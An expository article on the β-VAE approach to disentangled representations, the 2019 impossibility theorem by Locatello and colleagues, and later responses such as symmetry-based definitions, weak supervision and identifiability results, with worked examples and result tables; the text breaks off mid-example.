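# Critiques of disentanglement research and the response of Irina Higgins's program

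## What disentanglement promised, and how the β-VAE pursued it (2013 to 2018)

Disentanglement is the machine learning goal of training a neural network to represent separate properties of an input in separate parts of its internal description. A network that processes a picture of a chair turns it into a list of numbers, called its representation, and each number is one latent dimension. The representation is disentangled if, for example, one latent dimension follows the chair's width, another follows the angle of view, and neither responds to the other property. Researchers call these properties factors of variation because they vary independently from picture to picture. From 2016, Irina Higgins and her colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to obtain disentangled representations from unlabeled pictures, without telling the network what the factors were. Their method, the β-VAE, became the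 main target of later criticism.

### One picture, two codes

Suppose that pictures of a white square on a black background differ only in the square's size and its distance from the left edge. Two numbers are enough to describe each picture, but there are many ways to choose them.

| Picture | Disentangled code | Entangled code |
|---|---|---|
| size 2, position 5 | (2, 5) | (7, −3) |
| size 2, position 6 | (2, 6) | (8, −4) |
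| size 3, position 5 | (3, 5) | (8, −2) |

The disentangled code is size, then position. The entangled code is size plus position, then size minus position. The entangled code loses no information, since half the sum of its two numbers is the size, but moving or enlarging the square changes both numbers. A model trained on this code only with squares at position 5 could learn to identify large ones by the rule "first number above 7", and would then call the small square at position 6 large. With the disentangled code, a rule about the first number works at every position.

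Bengio, Courville and Vincent gave the field its intuition about disentanglement in *Representation Learning*, a 2012 review published in a journal in 2013. They assumed that several factors generate the data, and that most of what one learns about one factor holds across many settings of the others. They also distinguished disentangling from invariance. An invariant representation drops whatever a task does not need, such as lighting in face recognition. When a network is meant for many tasks, its designers can't tell in advance which factors it will need, so the review advised separating as many as possible and discarding as little as practical. *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) expressed a stronger hope, that separating the factors would almost solve the learning problem because a new task would then need only a simple rule on a few numbers. Bengio and colleagues left open what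 the training criterion should be, and even whether one needed anything beyond a good model of the data.

### From the VAE to the β-VAE

Higgins studied experimental psychology, then took a doctorate at Oxford on how the brain's auditory system processes speech, and brought that background to DeepMind. *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning* (Higgins, Matthey and colleagues, 2016), a forerunner of the β-VAE, based its training pressures on theories of how an infant's visual system learns.

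The β-VAE is a small change to the variational autoencoder (VAE), which consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes a picture $x$ and gives a mean $\mu_i$ and a spread $\sigma_i$ for each latent dimension $i$, which together describe a small cloud of possible codes. Training draws one code from this cloud, $z_i = \mu_i + \sigma_i\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random noise, and the decoder tries to rebuild the picture from it. The designer also chooses a prior, a simple distribution that the codes should stay close to. This is usually a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 in each latent dimension, independent of the others.

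Training adjusts both halves to make the following quantity as large as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - D_{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z))$$

Here $q(z|x)$ is the encoder's cloud, $p(x|z)$ is the probability that the decoder assigns to the original picture, and $p(z)$ is the prior. The first term rewards good reconstruction. With a Gaussian decoder, as *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) works out, it comes down to the squared error between the picture and its copy. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the cloud departs from the prior:

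$$D_{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \left(\mu_i^2 + \sigma_i^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma_i^2\right)$$

The KL term is zero when every mean is 0 and every spread is 1, but then all pictures share the same cloud and the code carries no information about them. To tell pictures apart, the encoder has to move the means or shrink the spreads. Both raise the KL term, which therefore penalizes information in the code. The whole expression is a lower bound on the log-probability of the data under the model, so *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) calls it the evidence lower bound.

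Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, multiplied that price by a number β:

$$\mathcal{L}_\beta = \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - \beta\, D_{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z))$$

With β = 1 this is the ordinary VAE. They derived the formula by seeking the best reconstruction subject to a cap on the KL term, with β as the multiplier for that constraint. The right value depends on the data and the network. They used 4 for simple shapes, 5 for chairs, 20 for computer-generated faces and 250 for photographs of celebrities. A high β blurs reconstructions, and the code can lose factors that alter only a few pixels. If β is so high that the code can no longer hold all the factors, they become entangled again.

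In 2017, the idea that a heavier penalty on information would separate the factors was a hypothesis. A tight limit on information favors a compact code, and the prior treats the latent dimensions as independent, so if independent factors generated the data, one latent dimension per factor should fit well. The argument's weakness is that rotation leaves the bell-curve prior unchanged, so the prior on its own gives no reason to prefer size and position to their sum and difference.

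Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, conceded that the cause of the alignment was "currently unknown" and proposed one. Some factors affect the pixels more than others. Misplacing a square by a few pixels badly damages the reconstruction, while a small error in its size does less damage, so an economical encoder should record position precisely and size coarsely. But the encoder sets one spread per latent dimension, so its cloud of codes for an image cannot be narrow along a diagonal. It can therefore give position and size different precision only by putting them in different dimensions. This is a decent argument for factors that matter unequally, but it doesn't explain why the 2017 model found horizontal and vertical position, which matter about equally, rather than a diagonal pair of axes.

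The evidence in the 2018 paper was partly indirect. On pictures of a single blob that varied only in its horizontal and vertical position, an ordinary VAE spread the two factors over four latent dimensions, and its reconstructions jumped suddenly as those dimensions were varied. A β-VAE with β = 150 used two dimensions, and its reconstructions changed smoothly. Burgess and colleagues also slowly raised the amount of information a model could carry about simple shapes. Below 5 nats (a nat is about 1.4 bits), it encoded only position. It added size at around 6 nats, and shape and rotation later. But they gave this model the true factors as input, so the experiment shows the order in which information about each factor becomes useful for reconstruction, not whether a network that has to find the factors itself will separate them.

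### Scoring a representation

To compare methods quantitatively, Higgins and colleagues devised a metric and built a dataset in which they controlled every way the images varied. It contains 737,280 small images, one for each combination of 3 shapes (heart, oval and square), 32 horizontal positions, 32 vertical positions, 6 sizes and 40 rotations.

1. Pick one factor at random, say size.
2. Generate pairs of images that agree in size and take random values of everything else.
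3. Encode both images of each pair, take the absolute difference in every latent dimension, and average over the pairs.
4. Train a linear classifier to tell from these averages which factor the pairs shared. Its accuracy is the score.

In a disentangled code, the latent dimension for size shows almost no difference when size is the shared factor, so the classifier can easily identify that factor. In the sum-and-difference code above, two squares that agree in size differ by equal amounts in both numbers, and so do two squares that agree in position. The classifier can then use only the overall amount of difference to distinguish the two cases.

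The β-VAE scored 99.23%, against 61.58% for the ordinary VAE and 73.5% for InfoGAN, a rival unsupervised method. DC-IGN, which had some labels to train on, reached 99.3%. Principal component analysis (PCA), a much older linear technique, scored 84.9%, well above the ordinary VAE.

Two details in the appendix make the result look less secure. The team trained ten copies of each model, differing only in random seed (the number that fixes a run's random starting point), scored each copy three times, and discarded the lower half of the thirty scores to remove a few runs that had failed in training. The 99.23% therefore describes the better half of the results and doesn't show how often an ordinary run fell short. The team also tested how well a linear classifier could read the actual value of each factor from the code. The β-VAE averaged 43.04% and PCA 41.25%, so its lead was less than 2 points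 on this task, which is closer to real use, compared with 14 points on the disentanglement metric.

Any score of this kind compares latent dimensions with known factors, so it needs the true factors as labels. Nobody has a full set of these labels for photographs of celebrities, so the researchers varied one latent dimension at a time, watched how the reconstructed face changed, and judged by eye. They chose β with the metric where they had labels and by inspection where they didn't. Training used no labels, but a person still had to decide which trained model was best. Higgins and colleagues acknowledged that alignment with factors people find intuitive was "not guaranteed", though they found it very common.

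### The claims for usefulness, and DARLA

By 2018 the group had claimed three practical benefits for disentangled representations: agents would learn from less data, what they learned would transfer to changed surroundings, and models could recombine known properties in new ways. The evidence was most complete for transfer. The evidence for recombination came from the 2016 paper, which tested a model on combinations of shape and size missing from its training data, and *SCAN* (2017), which linked the β-VAE's latent dimensions to symbols for visual concepts.

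In *DARLA*, Higgins, Pal and colleagues (2017) trained a reinforcement-learning agent (one that learns by trial and reward) in stages. A β-VAE first learned to encode images of the environment, with no task or reward. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained the agent to act on its codes. Finally, they moved the agent to altered surroundings and measured its reward without further training.

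One set of tests used a 3D game with a green room and a pink room. Cans and balloons were worth a point, and hats and cakes were worth minus one. During training the agent saw cakes and balloons in both rooms, but hats and cans only in the green one. The test put hats and cans in the pink room. An agent that had learned "can in a green room" as a single feature would fail there, but one that represented the can separately from the room should cope. The team ran this test with three learning algorithms, DQN, A3C and Episodic Control. In a separate set of tests, a robot arm had to reach for an object. The agent trained in simulation and was tested either in a changed simulation or on a real arm. The table gives the average reward per episode in the test condition.

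| Source of the agent's vision | DQN | A3C | Episodic Control | Simulated arm | Real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No separate vision stage | 1.86 | 5.32 | −0.41 | 97.64 | 94.56 |
| Denoising autoencoder | 7.83 | 6.74 | 5.59 | 85.15 | 100.72 |
| Entangled β-VAE (low β) | 3.45 | 15.66 | 5.69 | 84.77 | 59.99 |
| Disentangled β-VAE (DARLA) | 10.25 | 19.70 | 11.41 | 100.85 | 108.20 |

DARLA outscored these alternatives in every column, a strong result for 2017, but the size of its lead depends on the comparison. The paper's headline median improvement of 270% matches the A3C agent's rise from 5.32, its score with no separate vision stage, to 19.70 with DARLA. Adding an entangled encoder was enough to raise that agent's score to 15.66. DARLA's median gain over the five tests is about 80% against the entangled β-VAE and about 31% against the denoising autoencoder (a network that learns to fill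 in masked parts of images).

It is also unclear how much of that gain comes from disentanglement. The disentangled encoder was trained with a higher β than the entangled one, and a higher β compresses the code as well as separating its factors. In the arm tests DARLA's encoder used 8 of its 32 latent dimensions and the entangled one used all 32, so a more compact code might account for part of the advantage. Higgins and colleagues reported that, across encoders trained with different β, better disentanglement went with better transfer in the game (a correlation of 0.6). But their measure of disentanglement there was itself a transfer test, since it scored how well a linear classifier trained on some pairings of room and object recognized both in new pairings.

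According to the paper's appendix, DARLA was more data-efficient than agents with entangled vision, learning the original task faster. But its final reward on that task was about 20% lower than that of agents that could keep adjusting their vision.

Two questions were still open at the end of 2018. The first was whether the β-VAE reliably recovers the true factors from any random seed and on unlabeled data. The published scores left out the worse half of the runs, and the explanation for alignment was only a hypothesis. A proof published the next year made this problem much more serious. The second question was whether recovering the factors helps, especially with new combinations. DARLA's game could not settle that, because its encoder had seen every object in every room before the agent took its first step. The pink room with cans in it was new only to the part of the agent that chose actions.

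## The 2019 proof that unlabeled data are not enough

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) that no method can recover the true factors from unlabeled pictures unless it makes assumptions about how the pictures arose. The team, from ETH Zurich, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and Google Research, posted the paper in November 2018 and published it at the ICML conference in 2019. They also trained more than 12,000 models to test the β-VAE and its successors.

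### Theorem 1 and a worked example

The theorem starts from the field's usual assumption. Some process draws $d$ factors of variation, $z = (z_1, \dots, z_d)$, independently of one another and turns them into a picture $x$. Independence means that the density of $z$ is a product, $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$. If there are at least two factors, then there are infinitely many one-to-one functions $f$, each mapping the set of possible factor values onto itself, such that

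$$\frac{\partial f_i(u)}{\partial u_j} \neq 0 \ \text{ almost everywhere, for all } i, j, \qquad P(z \le u) = P(f(z) \le u) \ \text{ for all } u.$$

The inequality means that changing any one factor changes every number in $f(z)$, so $f(z)$ is completely entangled with $z$. The equation means that $f(z)$ and $z$ have the same distribution.

Take the white squares again, with size $z_1$ and position $z_2$. Suppose that both are independent and follow a standard normal distribution, the VAE's usual prior. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees and flipping one of them gives two new numbers:

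$$z'_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad z'_2 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Apart from the scale, this is the sum-and-difference code from the earlier table. The density of the original pair is $\frac{1}{2\pi}e^{-(z_1^2 + z_2^2)/2}$, which depends only on the sum of squares. The rotation leaves that sum unchanged: $z_1'^2 + z_2'^2 = z_1^2 + z_2^2$. So $z'_1$ and $z'_2$ are also independent standard normal variables.

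Two different processes could generate the same pictures of a square. The first samples size and position and renders the square. The second samples $z'_1$ and $z'_2$, computes the size as $(z'_1 + z'_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and the position as $(z'_1 - z'_2)/\sqrt{2}$, and then renders the square. Any given picture is equally likely under both. In the second process, a square of size 1 at position 0 has the code (0.71, 0.71), and moving it to position 1 changes both numbers, giving (1.41, 0). A network that has learned size and position is therefore disentangled if the first process generated the pictures and entangled if the second did. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the result holds even with infinite data.

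The theorem also covers priors without the bell curve's symmetry. If size and position are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, we can stretch each separately into a bell curve, rotate the pair, and squeeze each result back into the interval. With a 45-degree rotation, the point (0.84, 0.50) becomes (1, 0), then (0.71, 0.71), then (0.76, 0.76). The new numbers are also uniform and independent, but each depends on both size and position. Every rotation angle that isn't a multiple of 90 degrees gives a different function with these properties.

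The theorem applies only to methods that learn from samples of $P(x)$, the distribution of single pictures, and that must work for any generative model. Locatello and colleagues wrote that the task could still be possible in practice, since real data may have structure that a well-chosen inductive bias can exploit. The bias has to make the model prefer solutions that match the process behind the data. The proof also assumes independent factors, although Locatello and colleagues expected a similar result for dependent ones.

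The theorem implies that independent latent dimensions alone cannot explain the β-VAE's successes. Something else, such as the mechanism Burgess and colleagues proposed, must favor disentangled representations over entangled ones whose dimensions are equally independent. The theorem doesn't show that the β-VAE fails on any particular dataset.

### The precedent in nonlinear ICA

Statisticians already knew this problem from independent component analysis (ICA), which tries to recover independent sources from mixtures of them, such as several voices recorded by several microphones. If the mixing is linear and the sources are Gaussian, no method can recover them, because of the rotation described above. Linear mixtures of non-Gaussian sources can be separated because a sum of independent variables is, loosely speaking, closer to a bell curve than its parts are. An algorithm can therefore find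 the sources by searching for the combinations that look least Gaussian.

That remedy fails when the mixing is nonlinear, as Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) explain in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that the nonlinear problem has a vast number of solutions if the samples have no temporal or similar structure. From any two observed variables, one can construct a function of both that is independent of the first, so any observed variable could be taken for a source. Locatello and colleagues acknowledged this precedent and called their theorem "perhaps unsurprisingly" true. They added an explicit construction of two sets of factors that are completely entangled with each other, which connected the old result to the goal of disentanglement research.

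ICA researchers had also tried to solve this problem. The 1999 paper proposed strongly restricting the nonlinearity to make the solution unique, as Hyvärinen notes in *Publications*, an annotated list of his work. Later methods used extra information, such as the order of samples in time or a label attached to each one. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) credits the use of extra information with resolving the problem.

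### The experiment with 12,000 models

A theorem about arbitrary data doesn't show how well existing methods do on the usual test images. Locatello and colleagues compared six of these methods: the β-VAE, the variant by Burgess and colleagues that gradually raises the information limit, and four others (FactorVAE, β-TCVAE, DIP-VAE-I and DIP-VAE-II) that add different penalties to the VAE objective. They trained each method at 6 regularization strengths with 50 random seeds on 7 datasets, for a total of 12,600 models. Every model had the same architecture, optimizer and batch size, and 10 latent dimensions. The datasets were Higgins's simple shapes, three versions of them with added color, noise or a patch of Munch's *The Scream* as background, and one set each of cars, toys and 3D scenes. The team fixed the design in advance and scored the models on six disentanglement metrics, including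 Higgins's.

The scores of the six methods overlapped heavily, and none was consistently best. The choice of objective explained 37% of the variance in scores, averaged over the datasets. Objective and regularization strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41%. A lucky run with a poor setting often beat an unlucky run with a good one. The exact percentages depend on the range of strengths tested. A wider range would have given strength a larger share, and some methods might have done better outside the six values used. But these limits can't easily account for so large an effect of the seed. The β-VAE paper discarded the lower half of its scores, which hid this variation.

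Because luck plays such a large role, a user needs to be able to tell good runs from bad ones without labels. The team checked whether quantities that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error and the KL term, could identify good runs, and found no consistent pattern. They also tried choosing settings on a labeled dataset and using them for new runs. In each of 10,000 trials, they picked the setting with the best score for one seed, then compared a model trained with that setting and a different seed against a randomly chosen model. The transferred setting did at least as well in 80.7% of trials when the metric and the dataset stayed the same. The figure fell to 62.6% when only the metric changed, 59.3% when only the dataset changed, and 54.9% when both did. Since ties counted as wins, 54.9% is barely better than chance. The 80.7% result is of little practical use because it requires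 labels for the same dataset that the method is supposed to handle without them.

Most of these methods use a penalty to try to make the latent dimensions independent across the dataset. The penalties reduced the correlation between dimensions in codes sampled from the encoder's distributions. However, researchers normally use the mean of each distribution as the representation, and the dimensions of the means generally became more correlated as the penalty grew. DIP-VAE-I was the exception because it directly penalizes correlation between the dimensions of the means.

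### Do disentangled codes need fewer examples?

The team also tested one of the promised benefits of disentanglement, that a new task needs fewer examples when the factors are already separate. They trained classifiers to predict the value of each factor from a model's code, and measured efficiency by dividing the average accuracy after 100 examples by the average accuracy after 10,000. A model with 40% accuracy after 100 examples and 80% after 10,000 has an efficiency of 0.5. Models with higher disentanglement scores were not reliably more efficient.

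Locatello and colleagues cautioned that this result might not hold for better models, since theirs had mostly failed to disentangle, and that they had not tested other benefits such as interpretability and fairness. The ratio is also a blunt measure, since a useless code that gives 20% accuracy at both sample sizes gets a perfect score. Their longer version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), softens the summary slightly to say that disentanglement does not "necessarily" reduce the number of examples needed. They also questioned earlier positive results, writing that it wasn't clear whether DARLA, SCAN and similar systems had performed well because of disentanglement.

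Two of the critics, Locatello and Olivier Bachem, soon helped produce evidence in favor of disentanglement. In *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?*, van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2019) used puzzles modeled on an intelligence test, Raven's Progressive Matrices. Each puzzle is a grid of nine pictures with the last one missing. In every row, one to three factors, such as color and size, stay constant, and the solver must pick the missing picture from six candidates. The team trained 360 unsupervised models, froze their codes and trained 3,600 puzzle solvers on them.

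Solvers with more disentangled codes learned faster. For the first 20,000 training steps, Higgins's metric and the related FactorVAE score predicted a solver's accuracy much better than reconstruction quality did. By 100,000 steps the link with disentanglement had mostly disappeared, and reconstruction quality was the better predictor. Van Steenkiste and colleagues called the result complementary to the earlier negative one, which came from a much simpler task. Their "few samples" are few only by comparison, since each step used 32 new puzzles and 20,000 steps used 640,000. The benefit is real, but solvers with less disentangled codes largely catch up with more training, and getting the benefit still requires labels to identify which of the 360 codes are disentangled.

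### Learning from pairs of pictures

In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) removed that need by training on pairs of pictures that share some factors, like two nearby video frames in which the same object has moved. Nobody labels the factors or marks which ones changed.

The worked example shows why pairs help. If a square moves from position 0 to position 1 and keeps its size, one number changes in the size-and-position code, but both change in the rotated code. Requiring the model to explain the pair with a single changed number rules out the rotated code. The team proved that knowing how many factors changed, without knowing which, is enough to make the factors identifiable. The proof assumes that the factors are continuous, that the map from factors to pictures is smooth and invertible, and that the sets of shared factors vary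 enough from pair to pair to single out each factor.

In practice even the number of changes is unknown, so the algorithm estimates it:

1. Encode both pictures, and measure in each latent dimension how far apart the two clouds are.
2. Set a threshold halfway between the largest and the smallest of these distances.
3. Treat every latent dimension below the threshold as shared, and replace its two clouds with their average.
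4. Train on both pictures with the β-VAE objective.

The team trained 6,000 models with pairs and compared them with 9,000 unsupervised ones on five datasets, including one of photographs of a real robot arm. The models trained on pairs were clearly better disentangled, and β = 1, the ordinary VAE setting, usually worked best. They also performed comparably to the best unsupervised models picked using labels. The team could now use reconstruction error on the pairs to find good models, and low error correlated with more accurate predictions, fairer classifiers and faster learning on the reasoning puzzles.

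This is the critics' own most useful reply to the theorem, but a computer assembled the pairs from known factors, so the two members of each pair were certain to share some factors. In real video, the camera, the light and several objects can all change at once. Locatello and colleagues found that their method worked better when fewer factors changed, and they left data with unknown factors to future work.

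### Restricting how factors change the picture

Other researchers still used single unlabeled pictures but restricted the map from factors to pixels. In *When is Unsupervised Disentanglement Possible?*, Horan, Richardson and Weiss (2021) assumed local isometry, meaning that small steps of equal size in the factors change the picture by the same amount, whatever their direction. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the pixels with respect to the factors, the condition is $J^\top J = I$. They also assumed that the factors are not Gaussian.

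Each assumption rules out one of the constructions above. Stretching, rotating and squeezing changes the size of steps and so violates local isometry. A plain rotation preserves step sizes but changes the distribution of non-Gaussian factors. *On Pitfalls of Identifiability in Unsupervised Learning* (2022) warns that ruling out known counterexamples does not prove identifiability. Horan and colleagues proved identifiability through an algorithm. The classical method Hessian Eigenmaps recovers the factors up to a linear mixture, and linear ICA then undoes the mixture.

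Horan and colleagues tested the algorithm on white squares that moved in two directions and on eight sets of realistic pictures from an image generator, each with two factors, such as a cat's pose and its fur color. The algorithm found the factors in all eight sets, while the autoencoders they tried, including a β-VAE, did no better than PCA. On one set of cats, the algorithm's codes had a correlation of 0.97 with the true factors, compared with 0.39 for one of the autoencoders. The work has considerable limits. Each set had 3,000 pictures for only two factors, and the guarantee holds only as the number of pictures goes to infinity. Horan and colleagues stressed that their result does not contradict the impossibility theorem, because local isometry is itself an inductive bias.

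Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, obtained a much more general result. They dropped the demand that all factors change the picture equally strongly and required only that their effects be orthogonal:

$$\frac{\partial x}{\partial z_i} \cdot \frac{\partial x}{\partial z_j} = 0 \quad \text{for all } i \neq j$$

They proved that independent factors are identifiable without labels if at most one is Gaussian, given some further smoothness conditions and a rule against structure that appears only when several factors vary together. The method can still fail with two Gaussian factors. For example, if a square's horizontal and vertical positions follow the same bell curve, its positions along the two diagonals are also independent and have orthogonal effects. A second theorem allows dependent factors if they vary within limits and every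 combination of their values can occur.

To test the theory, Simon and colleagues trained 720 models on synthetic data with three, six or nine factors. The data were designed to satisfy the theory's assumptions. Models without the orthogonality constraint fitted the data equally well but failed to find the factors, while models with it often recovered them almost perfectly, even when the factors were dependent. Simon and colleagues describe how to enforce orthogonality efficiently for large images as an open problem.

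They present their theorems as a challenge to the claim that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible. The 2019 theorem still holds, because it concerns arbitrary generative models and theirs are restricted. But they did show that a fairly natural assumption can be enough. How natural it is depends on which factors one wants. When a white square grows around its center, its left and right edges both move outward, whereas a sideways shift moves them in the same direction. The products of the two effects at the left and right edges cancel, so the effects are orthogonal. If "position" instead means the position of the left edge, growth moves only the right edge and the effects are no longer orthogonal, so the assumption excludes left edge and size even though they are a sensible pair of properties.

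Wu (2026), in *Beyond ICA*, restricts the prior as well as the decoder. A mixture of several different bell curves, unlike a single one, generally changes under rotation, which can remove the ambiguity without labels. Wu proves that, for piecewise linear decoders such as ReLU networks, the factors can be recovered up to order, scale and shift if they are independent within each component of the mixture. Wu also notes that the symmetry-based definition of disentanglement that Higgins and her colleagues proposed in 2018 has no such theorem for any concrete class of models.

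## How Higgins's group responded: symmetry, inductive bias and model selection

Higgins's group must have started on its best-known answer to the impossibility theorem before the theorem appeared. *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018), which proposed a formal definition of the field's goal, is dated December 7, 2018, eight days after Locatello and colleagues posted their proof. Where it cites the proof, the paper suggests that an agent could find the right factors by acting in the world, which would supply the kind of bias the theorem calls for. But it mainly addressed an older disagreement among researchers about what counts as a factor of variation, whether one factor may occupy several latent dimensions, and whether a disentangled representation has a unique set of axes.

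### A definition based on symmetry

Higgins and colleagues began with transformations instead of a list of factors. A symmetry transformation is a reversible change that alters some properties of a thing and leaves others unchanged. Moving an apple, for example, changes its position but not its color. A set of transformations is a group if combining any two members gives another member and every member can be undone. All the shifts of an object around a ring form a group. If the object can also change color, the group of all its changes splits into two subgroups, shifts and color changes, and applying a shift and a color change in either order gives the same result.

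Let $w$ be a state of the world and $f(w)$ the code that the encoder produces from a picture of that state. Suppose that the group $G$ splits into subgroups $G_1, \dots, G_n$. The representation is disentangled with respect to this split if it meets three conditions:

1. Every transformation $g$ in the group has a counterpart that acts on codes.
2. The map $f$ is equivariant, meaning that $f(g \cdot w) = g \cdot f(w)$. Transforming the world and then encoding it gives the same code as encoding it and then transforming the code.
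3. The space of codes divides into subspaces $Z_1, \dots, Z_n$, and each subgroup $G_i$ changes only $Z_i$.

If the counterparts are also linear, so that a matrix can carry out each one, the representation is a linear disentangled representation.

Take an object on a ring of four positions, where a step from position 3 leads back to position 0. It can have one of four colors, which also form a ring. Each property gets a block of two numbers:

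| Position | Color | Block |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | red | (1, 0) |
| 1 | yellow | (0, 1) |
| 2 | green | (−1, 0) |
| 3 | blue | (0, −1) |

A green object at position 1 has the code (0, 1, −1, 0). One step along the ring multiplies the code by this matrix:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix rotates the position block by 90 degrees and leaves the color block unchanged. The result is (−1, 0, −1, 0), the code of a green object at position 2. Four steps restore the original code.

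A single number per ring is not enough for a linear code. A linear rule can only multiply that number by a constant $a$, and four steps must return it to its starting value, so $a^4 = 1$ and $a$ is 1 or −1. If $a$ is 1, the code never changes, and if $a$ is −1, positions 0 and 2 share a code. The basic definition allows one number with a nonlinear rule, such as "add 1, but go from 3 to 0".

The definition settles some old disagreements. Turning a book 90 degrees about one axis and then 90 degrees about another leaves it in a different orientation than the same turns in the opposite order. Rotations in 3D therefore don't split into separate subgroups for the three axes, and a disentangled representation has to keep an object's whole orientation in one subspace. A metric that requires one latent dimension per factor would penalize such a representation.

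Higgins and colleagues also trained Burgess and colleagues' β-VAE variant on pictures of an object that moved around a wraparound grid and changed shade. The model put horizontal position, vertical position and shade in separate latent dimensions, but it coded each one as a straight line rather than a ring. They judged the match by eye, so the result is more an illustration than a test.

### What is left of the theorem

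The theorem loses part of its force because the new definition is more lenient. It allows any axes within a subspace, so if position in the plane counts as one factor, the horizontal and vertical axes can be rotated freely. The formal version doesn't even require the subspaces to line up with the latent dimensions. In the sum-and-difference code for white squares, enlarging the square moves the code along one diagonal and shifting the square moves it along the other. The two diagonals qualify as separate subspaces, so a code that is completely entangled by the standard of the 2019 theorem passes the 2018 definition. This changes the goal, and the drawback is that someone who wants to read off the size still has to find out which diagonal carries it. Nonlinear mixtures, such as the stretched, rotated and squeezed code for uniform factors, generally fail the new definition too, and unlabeled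 pictures still can't rule them out.

The definition also takes the split of the group as given. The 16 states of the ring example allow another split, into "step and change color together" and "change color alone". A code for this split would store the position in one part and the color minus the position, counted around the ring, in the other. A step without a color change would then change both parts. Higgins and colleagues recognized that a group can split in ways that mix position and color. They called such splits unnatural, assumed that a useful split was already known, and left finding one to future work.

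Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat (2019), in *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments*, proved that still pictures are not enough to learn a symmetry-based disentangled representation. Suppose an object can be red, green or blue, and one action moves it to the next color. The order is red, green, blue in one world and red, blue, green in another. Both worlds produce the same pictures, but the action has different effects, so no single code can be equivariant for both. The learner needs transitions, each made up of a picture, an action and the picture that follows.

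Caselles-Dupré and colleagues built Forward-VAE, a model that learns this way. It assigns a trainable matrix to each action and adds a penalty to the usual VAE objective for the difference between the predicted and actual codes of the next picture. On a small wraparound grid with a single moving object, it learned almost exactly the rotation matrices that the theory prescribes. But its designers had decided in advance which block each action could change. When they let the model learn whole matrices, it still predicted the effects of actions well, but the code was no longer disentangled. The model therefore learned how the symmetries act from transitions, but it relied on the design to separate them. A later paper, *Learning Group Actions In Disentangled Latent Image Representations* (2025), tries to remove this manual step by learning the partition of the code together with the transformations.

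Even with transitions, the approach covers only some of an agent's actions. Eating an item is irreversible, so it cannot be part of a group, and a second object on the grid breaks the symmetry wherever it blocks the first one's path.

### Splitting the world by distances

The proof about still pictures treats each picture as an isolated item, but real pictures resemble one another to different degrees. A picture of an object at position 1 may look more like one with the object at position 2 than one with it at position 3. In *Disentangling by Subspace Diffusion*, Pfau, Higgins and colleagues (2020) asked whether these similarities could reveal the split without any actions. They said they hoped to escape the 2019 result, which they called "pessimistic", by looking for a product of groups instead of a product of independent distributions.

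Their algorithm, GEOMANCER, relies on holonomy, the effect of carrying an arrow around a closed loop without ever turning it. On a globe, an arrow carried this way from the equator to the north pole, down another meridian and back along the equator returns pointing in a different direction. On a flat sheet it would return unchanged. When several factors combine to form one space of data, loops can turn a direction within its own factor but never into another factor. GEOMANCER connects each data point to its nearest neighbors, estimates the local directions in which the data vary, and uses a random walk to approximate the average effect of all loops. If loops mix two directions, it assigns them to the same factor.

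This works only if the distances between data points are the true ones and each factor has nontrivial holonomy, as 3D rotation does. Lines and rings don't, so the guarantee doesn't cover factors like the size and position of a white square, which are the kind most earlier work had studied.

Pfau and colleagues tested the algorithm on images of two standard 3D models, a rabbit and a dragon, rendered in random orientations and lit from random directions. The table shows the average angle in radians between the true and recovered subspaces, where 0 means perfect recovery.

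| Input to GEOMANCER | Rabbit | Dragon |
|---|---|---|
| True factor values | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| Embedding built from the true nearest neighbors | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| True factor values after a random linear change | 1.42 | 1.26 |
| Pixels | 1.25 | 1.26 |
| β-VAE code | 1.30 | 1.15 |
| Chance | 1.26 | 1.26 |

The method separates orientation from lighting when it is given good distances between images. Its performance falls to chance after a linear change that preserves all the information but distorts the distances, and neither the pixels nor the group's own β-VAE provides distances that work. Pfau and colleagues concluded that unsupervised disentanglement now depends on whether a network can learn the right distances without supervision. This reformulation is useful, but in making it they conceded that the images alone had not been enough.

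### The bias hidden in the VAE

None of this explains why the β-VAE often found sensible factors. The best explanation came from outside the group, in Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius's *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (2018), which confirmed and sharpened what Burgess and colleagues had suspected. Rotating the code doesn't change the ideal VAE objective, but it does change the objective that programmers implement, because that version keeps the encoder's cloud of codes aligned with the axes. Rolínek and colleagues assumed that designers had chosen this restriction for computational convenience, hence the "by accident" in the title.

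They illustrate the effect with a decoder that turns two numbers into three:

$$(x, y) \mapsto (4x + y,\; -3x + y,\; 5x - y)$$

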